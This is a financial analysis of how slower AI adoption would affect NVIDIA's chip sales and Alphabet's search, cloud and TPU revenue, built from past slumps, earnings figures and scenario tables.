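| Year | Sudden slowdown: growth of base | Units bought | Gradual slowdown: growth of base | Units bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
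| 1 | 100% | 120 | 100% | 120 |
| 2 | 25% | 90 | 60% | 160 |
| 3 | 25% | 113 | 40% | 192 |
| 4 | 25% | 141 | 25% | 202 |

Unit purchases never fall if growth in compute slows gradually, but if it slows suddenly, they drop by a quarter and pass their old peak in the fourth year.

Long construction times and NVIDIA's queue of orders could make a slowdown gradual. A year or two ago, customers planned many of the data centres that will open in 2027, and they would probably finish most of them even if they started no new ones. Growth in compute has already slowed once. Epoch AI estimates that new computing capacity sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. NVIDIA's sales kept rising because 2.5-fold growth was still much faster than the fall in prices.

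But unit sales hold up better than revenue in a gradual slowdown. If a dollar bought 49% more compute each year, sales of 160, 192 and 202 units would bring in only as much as 107, 86 and 61 units at first-year prices.

Delays can also make the eventual fall in chip sales larger. If demand weakens while data centres are under construction, their owners add more compute than users need, then wait longer before ordering more chips.

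### NVIDIA's slumps of 2018 and 2022

Equipment makers' quarterly results from three earlier slumps show how far revenue fell and how long it took to pass its previous peak.

| Slump | Peak quarter | Lowest quarter | Fall | Time from peak to new high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, 2018 | $3.18bn (to October 2018) | $2.21bn (to January 2019) | 31% | 21 months |
| NVIDIA, 2022 | $8.29bn (to April 2022) | $5.93bn (to October 2022) | 28% | 15 months |
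| Cisco, 2001 | $6.75bn (to January 2001) | $4.30bn (to July 2001) | 36% | 63 months |

NVIDIA's gaming chips were also good at solving the puzzles behind Ethereum, a cryptocurrency. This sometimes made NVIDIA's sales as volatile as cryptocurrency itself, according to *Veni, Nvidia, vici*, an article about the company's rise. When cryptocurrency prices fell in 2018, miners stopped buying GPUs and sold many of their old ones. Shops had too much stock, so NVIDIA shipped fewer new chips until they had cleared it. Its gaming revenue fell 47% in two quarters.

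NVIDIA's data-centre business fits the accelerator effect more closely. Its revenue fell 20%, from $792 million in the quarter to October 2018 to $634 million in the quarter to April 2019, as hyperscalers paused their purchases. Demand for cloud services was still growing, and Amazon's cloud revenue rose 37% in 2019. NVIDIA's data-centre revenue passed its October 2018 peak 15 months later, in the quarter to January 2020.

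That pause did limited harm because the data-centre business was still small. Data-centre chips brought in almost $3 billion in 2019, slightly more than a quarter of NVIDIA's revenue (Pressman, 2020, *Nvidia introduces new graphics chips aimed at speeding A.I. apps*). Total revenue reached a new high in the quarter to July 2020, but part of the increase came from Mellanox, a networking company NVIDIA had just bought.

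NVIDIA's gaming revenue fell again in 2022, dropping 57% in two quarters, from $3.62 billion to $1.57 billion. Many people had bought new computers during the pandemic and didn't need another, and Ethereum stopped requiring mining in September. People kept playing video games, but they could use the chips they already had. Gaming revenue took three years to pass its old peak.

NVIDIA as a whole recovered much sooner because AI took off. Its data-centre revenue rose from $15.0 billion in fiscal 2023 to $47.5 billion in fiscal 2024, according to figures collected by Epoch AI. Without that increase, the 2022 slump would have lasted much longer than 15 months. NVIDIA would need another huge new business to recover from an AI slump in the same way, because only 7% of its revenue now comes from outside data centres.

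### Cisco and the telecom bust

Cisco sold much of the equipment that directs traffic around the internet, and its revenue growth gave almost no warning before sales fell in 2001. In its peak quarter, which ended that January, revenue was 55% higher than a year earlier. In the next quarter, revenue fell 30% from that peak.

Cisco's annual revenue fell from $22.3 billion in fiscal 2001 to $18.9 billion in each of the next two years, and did not pass its 2001 level until fiscal 2005. Internet traffic kept growing rapidly throughout, but Cisco's customers already had enough equipment to carry it. Cisco sold to ordinary businesses as well as telecom companies, but both groups cut back at the same time, so having a wide range of customers didn't prevent the fall in revenue.

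The companies building the networks fared worse. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003), a Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond study, dates the boom from 1997 and the bust from 2000. It attributes both to changes in technology and regulation, which made market forecasts highly uncertain and, in the end, highly inaccurate. Noam (2006) found that telecom companies had accumulated over $1 trillion of debt worldwide and that their capital investment fell by half. The industry stabilised in 2004, but its spending didn't return to boom levels.

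O'Trakoun (2025) compared the AI and telecom booms for the Richmond Fed in *Seeing Double*. Investment in AI-related equipment and software had grown about as fast as telecom investment did in the 1990s, but construction had started much earlier in the AI boom. Spending on data-centre buildings nearly tripled between late 2022 and mid-2025, while spending on communications buildings rose only 8% over the first ten quarters of the telecom boom. The construction figures are the better comparison because the equipment figures include a lot of computers and software unrelated to AI.

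O'Trakoun also notes that demand eventually caught up with the telecom networks, so the investment wasn't wasted. Similarly, overbuilding wouldn't prove that AI is useless. But the later demand was little help to the networks' original owners, many of whom, Croucher points out, didn't survive.

A surplus of AI chips should clear sooner than the surplus of telecom cables did. An optical fibre can stay in the ground for decades, and engineers can make it carry far more data by changing the equipment at each end. Chips age faster and eventually become too expensive to run compared with newer ones. Today's largest buyers also have much stronger businesses than the telecom start-ups had.

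AI compute has been growing so fast that even a moderate slowdown could reduce chip sales sharply. The price of compute is also falling by about a third a year, so after a three-year slump, a dollar would buy about 3.3 times as much compute as before. To match its peak revenue, the chip industry would then have to sell about 3.3 times as much compute as it sold at the peak.

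## What Google earns from search and cloud if AI adoption slows

Most of Google's revenue doesn't depend on anyone adding compute. Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *Alphabet shares fall 12.6% as AI Mode monetization trails traditional search* that advertising brings in about 64% of Alphabet's revenue. That share fell from 72% a year earlier because Cloud grew so fast, not because advertising shrank. A shortfall in AI would hurt Cloud directly, but it would affect search ads only by changing how people look things up and how much advertisers want to spend, and it isn't obvious that the effect would be bad.

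### Where the slowdown in Search came from

Splitting Search's growth into paid clicks and cost per click shows where it slowed. The 2026 figures come from Rijo's account of Alphabet's filing, and the 2025 figures come from Statementdog's *Google (GOOG) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of the third-quarter earnings call.

| Period | Paid clicks | Cost per click | Search revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | +7% | +7% | +14.5% |
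| First nine months of 2026 | +11% | +4% | about +16% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | +8% | +4% | +12% |

Clicks grew 11% over the first nine months but only 8% in the third quarter, so they must have grown 12% or 13% in the first half. The cost per click rose at the same pace throughout, so nearly all of this year's slowdown came from clicks. Compared with the third quarter of 2025, however, clicks grew slightly faster and the cost per click rose more slowly.

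In 网易's *谷歌母公司Alphabet(GOOGL.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese translation of Alphabet's October call, managers attribute the slowdown to exchange rates, weaker advertising in some industries, and the rapid growth of AI Mode, which earns less than ordinary search. AI Mode is a version of Google Search in which a Gemini model writes the answer and users can ask follow-up questions.

Exchange rates had helped earlier in the year. Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Revenue Hits 19% Growth* quotes Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, on a "strong FX tailwind" in the first quarter, which made foreign sales worth more in dollars. But exchange rates affect the dollar value of a click and not the number of clicks. If they had caused much of the slowdown, the slowdown should have shown up in the cost per click, unless advertisers were bidding more at the same time. Weaker advertising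 and AI Mode are therefore the likelier causes.

### What AI does to the value of a search

AI answers could raise Google's revenue by giving people more reasons to search. They also lead people to say more about what they want. Abu-Fadel reports that AI Mode searches are about three times as long as traditional ones, and that roughly one in five includes voice, an image or a document. A search that describes a knee injury, a budget and a marathon in April is much easier to match with an ad than a search for "running shoes".

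The danger is that people who get a good answer from an AI summary won't click on anything. In March 2025, the Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults, who clicked on an ordinary result on 8% of Google results pages with an AI summary and 15% of those without one. They hardly ever clicked on the links inside the summaries. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because Google tends to show summaries for questions that a few sentences can answer, and people might have clicked less on those pages anyway.

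An analysis of more than 400 news publishers, described by PPC Land, found that web search's share of their traffic fell from 51% in 2023 to 27% in the last quarter of 2025. This doesn't show that search traffic itself halved, because the share would also fall if traffic from other sources grew.

Neither study measured clicks on ads, which are what Google is paid for. AI answers could eliminate many clicks from searches for facts, such as the date of a battle, without costing Google any revenue, because those searchers would not have clicked on an ad anyway. Someone who reads an AI answer comparing car insurance still has to go somewhere to buy it, and may click on an ad to get there.

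Google's own statements are the best evidence on ads, and they differ for its two AI products. According to Statementdog, Google said in October 2025 that AI Overviews, the summaries above ordinary results, earned about as much as traditional search. A year later, it said that AI Mode did not. Slashdot's *Google Struggling to Make AI Mode Searches Pay* (2026) quotes Schindler telling worried investors that "the majority of AI Mode queries are incremental", meaning that people wouldn't otherwise have made most of them.

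A majority may not be enough. Suppose 1,000 ordinary searches earn Google 5 cents each, or $50 in total, and people then make 200 searches in AI Mode, which earn 2 cents each.

| How many of the 200 AI Mode searches are new | Total searches | Revenue | Change in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 1,200 | $54 | +8% |
| 120 | 1,120 | $50 | 0% |
| None | 1,000 | $44 | −12% |

In the middle row, 60% of AI Mode searches are new, but Google's total revenue doesn't change because the other 80 searches earn 2 cents each and replace ordinary searches that earned 5 cents. In general, AI Mode adds revenue only if the share of its searches that replace ordinary ones is smaller than the ratio of revenue per AI Mode search to revenue per ordinary search, which is 40% in this example. Google hasn't published the share or the ratio.

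In the same row of the example, searches rise 12% while revenue stays flat, which shows how Pichai and Roach could both be right. Xinhua reported Pichai as saying that searches were growing at their fastest rate in five years, and he also said that searches with a commercial purpose were growing. Roach says that new AI queries are cannibalising Google's core business.

Pichai gave no figure for the growth in searches, so his claim is hard to use. If searches had grown 15%, say, an 8% rise in paid clicks would mean about 6% fewer paid clicks per search. Roach gives no figures for cannibalisation either, and revenue growth of 12% doesn't fit the word well. But the quarterly totals give him some support. Search revenue barely grew from the second quarter, when it was $63.3 billion according to PPC Land, to the third, when it was $63.35 billion. It had grown by more than 4% between the same two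 quarters of 2025.

Google is trying to close the gap by selling more ads. It has extended AI Mode ads from the United States to other countries and begun showing American users ads during longer conversations. If AI Mode searches in the example earned 3 cents instead of 2, the middle row would show a 4% gain. Pichai compares the present with the move to smartphones more than a decade ago, when Google also worked on the product before the advertising. Back then, the cost per click fell for years because ads on small screens were worth less, but clicks rose fast enough to more than make up for it. Clicks are slowing now, so the comparison is only mildly reassuring.

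Slower adoption of AI Mode might help Google's revenue for a while, because people who went back to regular search would be using a product that earns more than AI Mode. Google would also save the cost of generating AI Mode's answers.

AI answers matter less to the ads Google places on other companies' websites and apps. These ads appeared 14% less often in the third quarter, while the price per appearance rose 14%. This business brings in $7.45 billion a quarter, about 6% of Alphabet's revenue, and Google pays much of that to the sites. Even a steep decline would therefore have little effect on Alphabet's growth.

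### Whether Google gains if chatbots disappoint

Some investors see Google as hedged against slower AI adoption. If chatbots succeed, Google has Gemini and a cloud business that sells to other AI companies. If they disappoint, it loses some of that revenue but keeps searches that might otherwise have gone to ChatGPT and other chatbots.

How much relief Google would get from chatbot competition depends on what goes wrong with AI. If people tire of chatbots, most of their questions would presumably return to Google. Tighter financing could have a similar effect, because a company like OpenAI, which loses money, might have to limit its free service. If technical progress slowed, however, chatbots would stay as good as they are now and Google would get no relief. A faster fall in token prices would make competition worse for Google, because rivals could offer free answers more cheaply.

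Google's record before and after chatbots gives some idea of how much is at stake. These figures come from Alphabet's annual and quarterly results.

| Year | Search revenue | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $98.1bn | 15% |
| 2020 | $104.1bn | 6% |
| 2021 | $149.0bn | 43% |
| 2022 | $162.5bn | 9% |
| 2023 | $175.0bn | 8% |
| 2024 | $198.1bn | 13% |
| 2025 | $224.5bn | 13% |

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so Search had almost no competition from chatbots through 2022. The pandemic makes 2020 and 2021 hard to use for comparison. In 2019, the last year before it, Search grew 15%, only slightly faster than in 2024 and 2025, when hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT.

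Search is therefore probably only a small hedge against slower AI adoption. Google can win back only the search revenue that chatbots have taken, and its growth since 2022 suggests that they haven't taken much, although it might have grown faster without them. If chatbots have cost Search about 6% of its revenue, recovering all of that would add $3.8 billion a quarter, only enough to offset a 12% fall in Cloud revenue.

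Google has feared that a much better AI assistant would eventually replace the search box. A disappointing few years for AI would make that less likely, which would help Google keep its revenue but wouldn't make that revenue grow any faster than it does now.

The table also shows that search revenue can fall for reasons unrelated to chatbots. Advertisers cut their budgets when business is bad. Search revenue fell about 10% year over year in the second quarter of 2020, as the pandemic closed shops and stopped travel, and about 2% in the last quarter of 2022, when many companies were cutting costs. If the end of the AI boom brought on a recession, as Perkins expects, Google could lose cloud customers and advertisers in the same year, and search would then fail as a hedge against an AI slowdown.

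Even so, past falls in Search revenue were brief. It grew 8% or 9% a year in 2022 and 2023, when advertising was weak and AI did little to help, and that is a reasonable guide to a poor year without a serious recession.

### What Google Cloud sells

Google Cloud grew 34% in the third quarter of 2025, according to Quartz. Growth reached 63% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026). It then rose to 82% in the second quarter and 103% in the third. These figures combine several quite different products, which would fare differently if AI adoption slowed.

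| What customers buy | How they usually pay | Likely effect of a shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary services, such as storage, databases, security and office software | By use, or per employee | Slower growth |
| Rented AI chips | By the hour, or under contracts of several years | Lower rents and idle chips as contracts end |
| Use of Gemini and other models | Mostly by the token | Lower prices, and fewer tokens from customers who gain little |
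| Complete TPU systems | Once, around delivery | A sharp fall in new orders |

Alphabet doesn't publish revenue for any of these lines, and what it has said about them fits a wide range of figures. On the October call, its managers said that Google Cloud Platform, which sells computing and AI rather than office software, brings in the vast majority of Cloud's revenue. They also said Cloud would have grown very strongly even without TPU systems. According to Rijo, Alphabet described those systems in its results as "a meaningful contributor to revenue growth".

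In the third quarter of 2023, before AI made much difference to its sales, Google Cloud had revenue of $8.4 billion. If all of that came from ordinary services, and they have since grown by 15% to 25% a year, they would now bring in roughly $12.8 billion to $16.4 billion a quarter, or 42% to 53% of Cloud's revenue. Cloud as a whole grew 26% in 2023.

The remaining $14 billion to $18 billion would come from AI. Google's API sales would make up about $4 billion of this, based on the earlier estimate at $1 per million tokens. The other $10 billion to $14 billion would come from rented chips, TPU systems and everything else. The growth rates and token price are guesses, so these figures could easily be wrong by several billion dollars.

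About half of Cloud's revenue comes from services that businesses would want without AI. A company that keeps its customer records in a Google database will still need them and can't easily move them. But some of this revenue also depends on AI. Businesses that use Gemini buy more storage, databases and security too, according to NetEase. An AI start-up that fails stops paying for all of these services.

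Google should keep earning revenue from Gemini wherever the work it does is already worth more to customers than the tokens cost. Revenue from renting out chips is harder to predict, because prices at renewal depend on how much spare compute is available.

Signed contracts should also support Cloud's growth for a while. Google expects to turn slightly more than 55% of Cloud's $561 billion backlog into revenue over the next 24 months. If every customer paid, that would average about $154 billion a year even without new contracts, compared with Cloud's current annual rate of $123 billion.

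Under the same schedule, a default by AI labs would cost Google more in the first two years than estimated earlier, because that estimate spread the backlog evenly over five years. If the labs owe 40% of the backlog and fail to pay half of what they owe, Google would lose about $31 billion a year in those two years rather than $23 billion.

For now, Google has more demand than it can serve. Pichai said Google was working to add capacity, and it planned to rent more compute from other companies in the fourth quarter, which would lower Cloud's profit margin. If demand fell slightly short of expectations, Google could presumably rent less before any of its own machines stood idle. How quickly it could cut back depends on the terms of its rental contracts.

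### Selling TPUs and taking sales from NVIDIA

Google expects revenue from complete TPU systems, which customers install in their own data centres, to rise markedly in 2027.

Google's cloud revenue would fall faster in a downturn if Google sold its systems instead of renting them out. Suppose it can either sell a system for $100 or rent it out for $8 a quarter over five years. Renting brings in more in total ($160), but selling puts $100 into one quarter's revenue. If new orders then stop, the rented system still brings in $8 the next quarter, while the sold one brings in nothing. The more TPUs Google sells, the more its cloud revenue will depend on new orders, as NVIDIA's does.

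TPU sales also put Google in direct competition with NVIDIA. As long as compute is scarce, each company takes few sales from the other, because a customer who buys TPUs leaves more GPUs for other customers who are waiting. Once supply meets demand, a data centre with limited room that buys more of one company's chips will buy fewer of the other's.

Alphabet's inventory gives an idea of the size of its TPU sales business. Rijo found that inventory rose from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion in September 2026. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, told analysts that all of the TPU-related inventory was for contracts customers had already signed. If the whole $10.9 billion increase was TPU equipment, and Google kept half of the sale price as gross profit, selling that equipment would bring in about $22 billion in revenue.

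That would equal 18% of Cloud's current annual revenue but only 3% of the $740 billion NVIDIA expects in fiscal 2028. Full-year sales could be higher, since Google could fill and empty its warehouses several times. But Google would have to sell several times this amount before TPU sales alone seriously hurt NVIDIA. The TPUs that Google rents out or uses itself also displace GPUs, and Google has been renting out and using TPUs for much longer than it has been selling them.

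In 2025, Google signed OpenAI and Meta as cloud customers and agreed to supply Anthropic with its TPU chips. Quartz reported the view that TPUs could be a "huge threat" to NVIDIA. Large AI developers are the most natural customers for TPUs because they have engineers who can adapt software written for GPUs. Smaller businesses would find that work harder to justify. In a slump, the lower price of TPUs might persuade more companies to do it, though NVIDIA could respond by cutting its own prices.

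If a customer cancelled, Google could put the unsold systems in its own data centres and use them for Search or Gemini in place of chips it was about to buy. NVIDIA mostly lacks this option. Google would lose the revenue but save some capital expenditure.

### Growing revenue and shrinking cash

Alphabet's latest results already show revenue and cash moving in opposite directions.

| Alphabet, third quarter | 2025 | 2026 |
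|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $102.3bn | $127.6bn |
| Operating income | $31.2bn | $40.6bn |
| Cash from operations | $48.4bn | $42.3bn |
| Capital expenditure | $24.0bn | $51.4bn |
| Free cash flow | $24.5bn | −$9.1bn |
| Depreciation | $5.6bn | $8.4bn |

Capital expenditure more than doubled to $51.4 billion, which was more than the $39.2 billion operating income of Google Services, the segment that includes Search and YouTube. Alphabet also collected less cash from its operations than a year before, partly because it paid a $5.2 billion European fine and put $3.2 billion into inventory during the quarter. Without those two payments, free cash flow would have been close to zero.

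Alphabet plans to spend $195 billion to $205 billion on capital expenditure in 2026, up from the $175 billion to $185 billion it forecast on Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* at the start of the year. To reach the new range, it has to spend $63 billion to $73 billion in the last quarter. Its operations have brought in about $42 billion a quarter this year, so at that rate capital expenditure would exceed operating cash flow by $21 billion to $31 billion that quarter. Alphabet expects capital expenditure to rise significantly again in 2027.

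Investors have been willing to fund the shortfall. In the third quarter, Alphabet issued $28.7 billion of bonds and sold $12.4 billion of new shares, more than four times what it needed to cover its negative free cash flow. It bought back no shares. The company is in no danger of running out of money, but unlike a year ago, it now relies partly on outside financing.

Profit has held up much better than cash because Alphabet deducts the cost of a data centre from profit gradually, as depreciation. Depreciation rose 49% over the year, while capital expenditure rose 114%. If Alphabet spent $200 billion in a year, with two-thirds going on servers and networking equipment that last six years and one-third on buildings that last 20, that spending would add about $25.5 billion to annual depreciation. That is $6.4 billion a quarter, compared with the $8.4 billion a quarter Alphabet now records for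 all its assets.

Profit could fall even as revenue grew. If AI demand stalled, Cloud stopped growing and the rest of the company added $9 billion to quarterly revenue over the next year, total revenue would rise 7%. After salaries, payments to partners and other ordinary costs, $4 billion of the added revenue would be left. The additional $6.4 billion of depreciation would more than offset that, so operating income would fall by $2.4 billion, or 6%.

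Alphabet's managers expect the return on the whole investment programme to be well above the cost of capital. Cloud's results so far support this. Its operating margin rose from 23.7% to 36.2% in a year, even as new data centres opened. But Cloud earned that margin while customers were competing for capacity. Depreciation is the same whether a server is busy or idle, so the margin could fall quickly if rents dropped or servers sat idle.

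### What Google could cut

Google could improve its cash flow much faster than its profit. In the third quarter, its operations generated $42.3 billion in cash, so cutting capital expenditure by 18% would have been enough to avoid negative free cash flow. Halving capital expenditure would have left more than $16 billion in free cash flow. Depreciation would still have risen, weighing on profit, as data centres from earlier orders opened.

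Some of the spending is hard to stop. Alphabet has committed to $924.4 billion of purchases over many years, about 1.8 times its current annual revenue. These include chips, servers, electricity and video rights. Leases on data centres and energy supplies that haven't started yet add another $130.5 billion. Google could probably negotiate delays on some of these commitments, as large customers often can, but suppliers who had built factories for it would want something in return.

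Google could most easily give up land it hasn't built on and servers it hasn't ordered. Stopping work on a half-finished data centre is a harder decision, because it saves the remaining cost but leaves a building that earns nothing. It could also move idle cloud servers to Search or to training Gemini and buy fewer new ones.

Google would probably cut its NVIDIA purchases before its TPU orders, since TPUs let it avoid paying NVIDIA's margin and it has promised to buy parts for them. For example, if it spent $60 on TPU systems and $40 on NVIDIA systems, then cut the total by 20% without reducing its TPU orders, its spending with NVIDIA would fall by half. The main limits on such a cut are any firm orders Google has placed with NVIDIA and the number of cloud customers who insist on GPUs.

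## Growth rates under slower adoption

A slowdown in AI would hurt both companies, but Alphabet has a large business that could keep growing without AI and NVIDIA doesn't. The growth rates below give a sense of how much this difference matters in four scenarios: customers carry out their AI spending plans, expand more slowly, hold quarterly spending flat, or cut it. These rates are original calculations from reported figures, not forecasts by either company or by analysts, and they depend heavily on the stated assumptions.

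### How far AI sales could fall before total revenue did

Based on the quarterly figures Xinhua reported, each percentage point of growth in Services adds about 0.75 points to Alphabet's total growth, and each point in Cloud adds about 0.24.

If Services grew 11% again and Cloud stayed flat, Alphabet's quarterly revenue would rise by $10.6 billion, or 8%. Cloud revenue would have to shrink by about a third to cancel that gain. If Services grew only 5%, a 16% fall in Cloud revenue would cancel the gain.

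This protection weakens as Cloud grows. If Cloud grows 60% over the next year and Services grows 11%, a 24% fall in Cloud the year after would cancel out another 11% rise in Services.

NVIDIA has almost no protection of this kind. If its businesses outside data centres grew 42% again, they would add $3.4 billion a quarter, enough to offset a 3% fall in data-centre sales. If data-centre sales fell by a third, NVIDIA's total revenue would drop by about 28% even with that growth.

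### Alphabet in four scenarios

The table compares quarterly revenue with the same quarter a year earlier, starting with the quarter ending in September 2026. The small amount of revenue outside Services and Cloud stays constant.

| Scenario | Services | Cloud | Alphabet's growth, first year | Alphabet's growth, second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans met | +11% a year | +60%, then +40% | +23% | +20% |
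| Slower growth | +10% a year | +25% a year | +14% | +14% |
| Plateau | +8% a year | 0% | +6% | +6% |
| Cut | +5% a year | −20%, then 0% | −1% | +4% |

Alphabet doesn't forecast its own revenue, so the Cloud figures for "plans met" are a judgement. Cloud growth of 60% would be a big slowdown from 103%, but it would keep Alphabet's total growth close to today's 25%, because Cloud now makes up more of the company.

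The 25% growth rate in the slower case comes from Google Cloud's backlog. If Cloud grew at that rate for two years, it would bring in about as much revenue over that period as Google expects from contracts it has already signed. Cloud could therefore grow that fast without signing new contracts, provided its customers paid.

Services grows 8% in the plateau, as Search did in the weak advertising market of 2023. In the cut, revenue from Cloud's ordinary services stays flat, while its AI business, roughly half of Cloud, loses about 40% of its revenue.

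Even then, Alphabet's revenue barely falls, and only for a year. A recession would make the cut considerably worse. Alphabet's revenue would fall 5% in the first year if Services stopped growing, and 9% if Services shrank by 5%.

### Growth after sales stop rising

NVIDIA's yearly growth is a poor guide to how its sales are changing at the end of the year. Quarterly revenue was $81.6 billion at the start of fiscal 2027 and is forecast to reach $130 billion by the end. If it then stayed at $130 billion, annual revenue would still grow in fiscal 2028, because that level is far above the fiscal 2027 quarterly average. Economists call this effect *carry-over*.

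The current quarter has an extra week, which makes the carry-over look larger than it is. At the forecast rate of about $9.3 billion a week, revenue would be $120.7 billion in a normal 13-week quarter and $483 billion in a 52-week year. Fiscal 2027 revenue should total about $424 billion, so NVIDIA would report 14% growth for fiscal 2028 even if weekly sales stayed at that rate. Without correcting for the extra week, the growth estimate would be 23%.

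NVIDIA's forecast has a 3% margin, so the carry-over is between 12% and 16%. The next table shows what each quarter's results would be if sales stayed flat.

| Quarter of fiscal 2028 | Revenue if weekly sales stay flat | Revenue a year earlier | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $120.7bn | $81.6bn | +48% |
| Second | $120.7bn | $96.2bn | +25% |
| Third | $120.7bn | $115.8bn | +4% |
| Fourth | $120.7bn | $130.0bn (14 weeks) | −7% |

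Reported growth would go from 48% in the first quarter to -7% in the fourth, although nothing had changed all year. The fourth-quarter fall would come entirely from that quarter being a week shorter than the same quarter a year earlier.

Carry-over can also hide a decline. If weekly sales fell by about 5% every quarter, fiscal 2028 revenue would roughly match fiscal 2027's, even though NVIDIA would by then be selling 19% less per week than it does now.

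Alphabet's annual results would get some of the same boost because Cloud was much smaller in early 2026 than it is today. The table of Alphabet's scenarios doesn't include this effect because it compares single quarters.

### NVIDIA in four scenarios

These scenarios follow NVIDIA's data-centre sales from the current quarter onward, corrected for the extra week. They assume that data centres bring in 93% of this quarter's revenue, as they did last quarter. They also assume that NVIDIA's other businesses keep selling at this quarter's weekly rate, which would still make their annual revenue about 10% higher than in fiscal 2027.

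| Scenario | Data-centre sales | Fiscal 2028 revenue | Growth in fiscal 2028 | Growth in fiscal 2029 | Total weekly sales at the end of fiscal 2028, against now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans met | Enough for NVIDIA's 75% forecast, then +5% a quarter | $741bn | +75% | +42% | +93% |
| Slower growth | +5% a quarter | $542bn | +28% | +20% | +20% |
| Plateau | Flat | $483bn | +14% | 0% | 0% |
| Cut | −20% in each of two quarters, then flat | $339bn | −20% | −5% | −33% |

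NVIDIA would have to increase revenue by about 18% a quarter to meet its forecast at a steady pace. Revenue rose 18% in the July quarter and 20% in the October quarter, so NVIDIA would have to keep up its recent pace for another year, starting from much higher revenue. It expects weekly sales to rise only 4% this quarter.

Together, the two steps in the cut reduce data-centre sales by 36%, about as much as Cisco's revenue fell in 2001 and somewhat more than NVIDIA's fell in its 2018 and 2022 slumps.

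After such a cut, NVIDIA's fiscal 2029 revenue would be about $321 billion. That is 24% less than the company expects for fiscal 2027 but still about 50% more than the $215.9 billion it reported for fiscal 2026, so a severe slump would undo roughly half of the growth expected in fiscal 2027.

The last column gives the fair comparison with Alphabet because it measures where sales end up. In a plateau, NVIDIA would report 14% growth for the year, and Alphabet's quarterly revenue would be up 6%. NVIDIA's sales would have stopped rising while Alphabet's were still growing, even though NVIDIA's growth figure would be higher.

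### Compute, cancelled plans and prices

The table below uses the accelerator formula to calculate how fast the world's installed base of compute would grow in each scenario. It again assumes that the base triples in 2026, owners retire 5% of it in 2027, and a dollar buys 49% more compute than the year before. It also assumes that total spending on AI chips grows as fast as NVIDIA's revenue.

The table also shows how much customers who plan to double their purchases would have to cut from those plans, or from their real needs if their forecasts are 14% too high.

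| Scenario | Growth of world compute in 2027 | Cut in plans if forecasts are accurate | Cut in plans if forecasts are 14% too high | NVIDIA's growth if prices are also 15% lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans met | 2.7-fold | Up to 12.5% | None | +50% |
| Slower growth | 2.3-fold | 36% | 27% | +10% |
| Plateau | 2.1-fold | 43% | 35% | −2% |
| Cut | 1.8-fold | 60% | 54% | −31% |

Compute grows quickly in all four cases. Even when NVIDIA's revenue falls by a fifth, the world has nearly 80% more compute at the end of 2027 than at the start, so AI users might not notice the downturn.

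A plateau throughout fiscal 2028 seems unlikely unless financing tightens sharply or several large buyers lose confidence at about the same time. Because of the accelerator, a plateau would only require compute to grow 2.1-fold in 2027 instead of tripling again. But customers would then have to give up more than a third of the chips they really need, or more than two-fifths if their forecasts are accurate. Many of them have already arranged buildings and power for those chips.

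The shortage would probably delay a cut as well. Suppose NVIDIA's queue of customers keeps data-centre sales growing 10% a quarter for the first half of fiscal 2028, and sales then drop 20% in each of the next two quarters. Revenue for the year would still be 15% higher than in fiscal 2027, slightly more than in the plateau scenario. It would then fall 22% in fiscal 2029.

Lower prices could do as much harm as lost orders. If NVIDIA cut prices by 15% at the start of fiscal 2028 and sold the same number of systems as in the plateau, 14% growth would become a 2% fall. A cut of that size would slightly more than undo its recent price increases. Lower prices would probably attract some additional orders, but not from customers who lack the power or money for another data centre.

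### What analysts expect

Analysts expected less of NVIDIA before August, and different collections of their estimates agree on how much less. *Nvidia postQ* (Kyal, 2026) takes the 44% growth forecast from the data company Visible Alpha. Morningstar's *Nvidia earns upgrade as AI buildouts accelerate* puts both Morningstar's earlier estimate and the consensus from FactSet, another data company, at around $570 billion.

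The next table compares these forecasts with a single base, the $424 billion that NVIDIA should earn in fiscal 2027. It also includes the projection Ma reported that hyperscalers' spending will rise 25% in 2027, on the assumption that all of NVIDIA's sales grow at the same rate.

| Forecast for fiscal 2028 | Revenue | Growth on $424bn |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler spending rises 25% | $530bn | 25% |
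| Slower-growth scenario | $542bn | 28% |
| Analysts before 26 August | About $570bn | 35% |
| NVIDIA in August | $690bn–$700bn | 63%–65% |
| NVIDIA in November | $741bn | 75% |

Analysts' 44% growth rate becomes 35% here because NVIDIA has sold more this year than they assumed. To reach $570 billion in sales, NVIDIA would need to increase weekly sales by about 7% a quarter, compared with 18% to meet its own forecast.

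About $40 billion of the $171 billion gap between NVIDIA's forecast and the earlier consensus comes from the starting point. Analysts' numbers implied fiscal 2027 revenue of about $396 billion, and applying their 44% growth rate to the newer figure of $424 billion would give $610 billion the following year. The remaining $131 billion comes from different expectations about growth. NVIDIA's forecast deserves more weight on how much it can deliver, because NVIDIA knew what its suppliers had promised and what customers were asking for, and analysts didn't. It has no such advantage in judging whether lenders will still be willing to finance data centres a year from now.

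Analysts have been too cautious lately. July-quarter revenue was 4.2% above the consensus Kyal used. October-quarter revenue was about 6% above the $109 billion analysts expected, according to Oreskovic, and they had forecast only $125 billion for the current quarter. Underestimates of that size add up if they recur every quarter, but they would not have prepared anyone for a sudden fall. Cisco's results were also strong until just before its slump.

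AI labs may account for much of the disagreement. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Projects 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue Growth* (2026) reports Kress's estimate that the major frontier labs would contribute about 15% of NVIDIA's data-centre revenue in 2026. That is about $59 billion. If these are the same labs that she expects to provide a quarter of next year's business, their purchases would have to more than triple and would account for 40% of NVIDIA's forecast growth. If the labs bought only as much as this year, NVIDIA would grow 45%.

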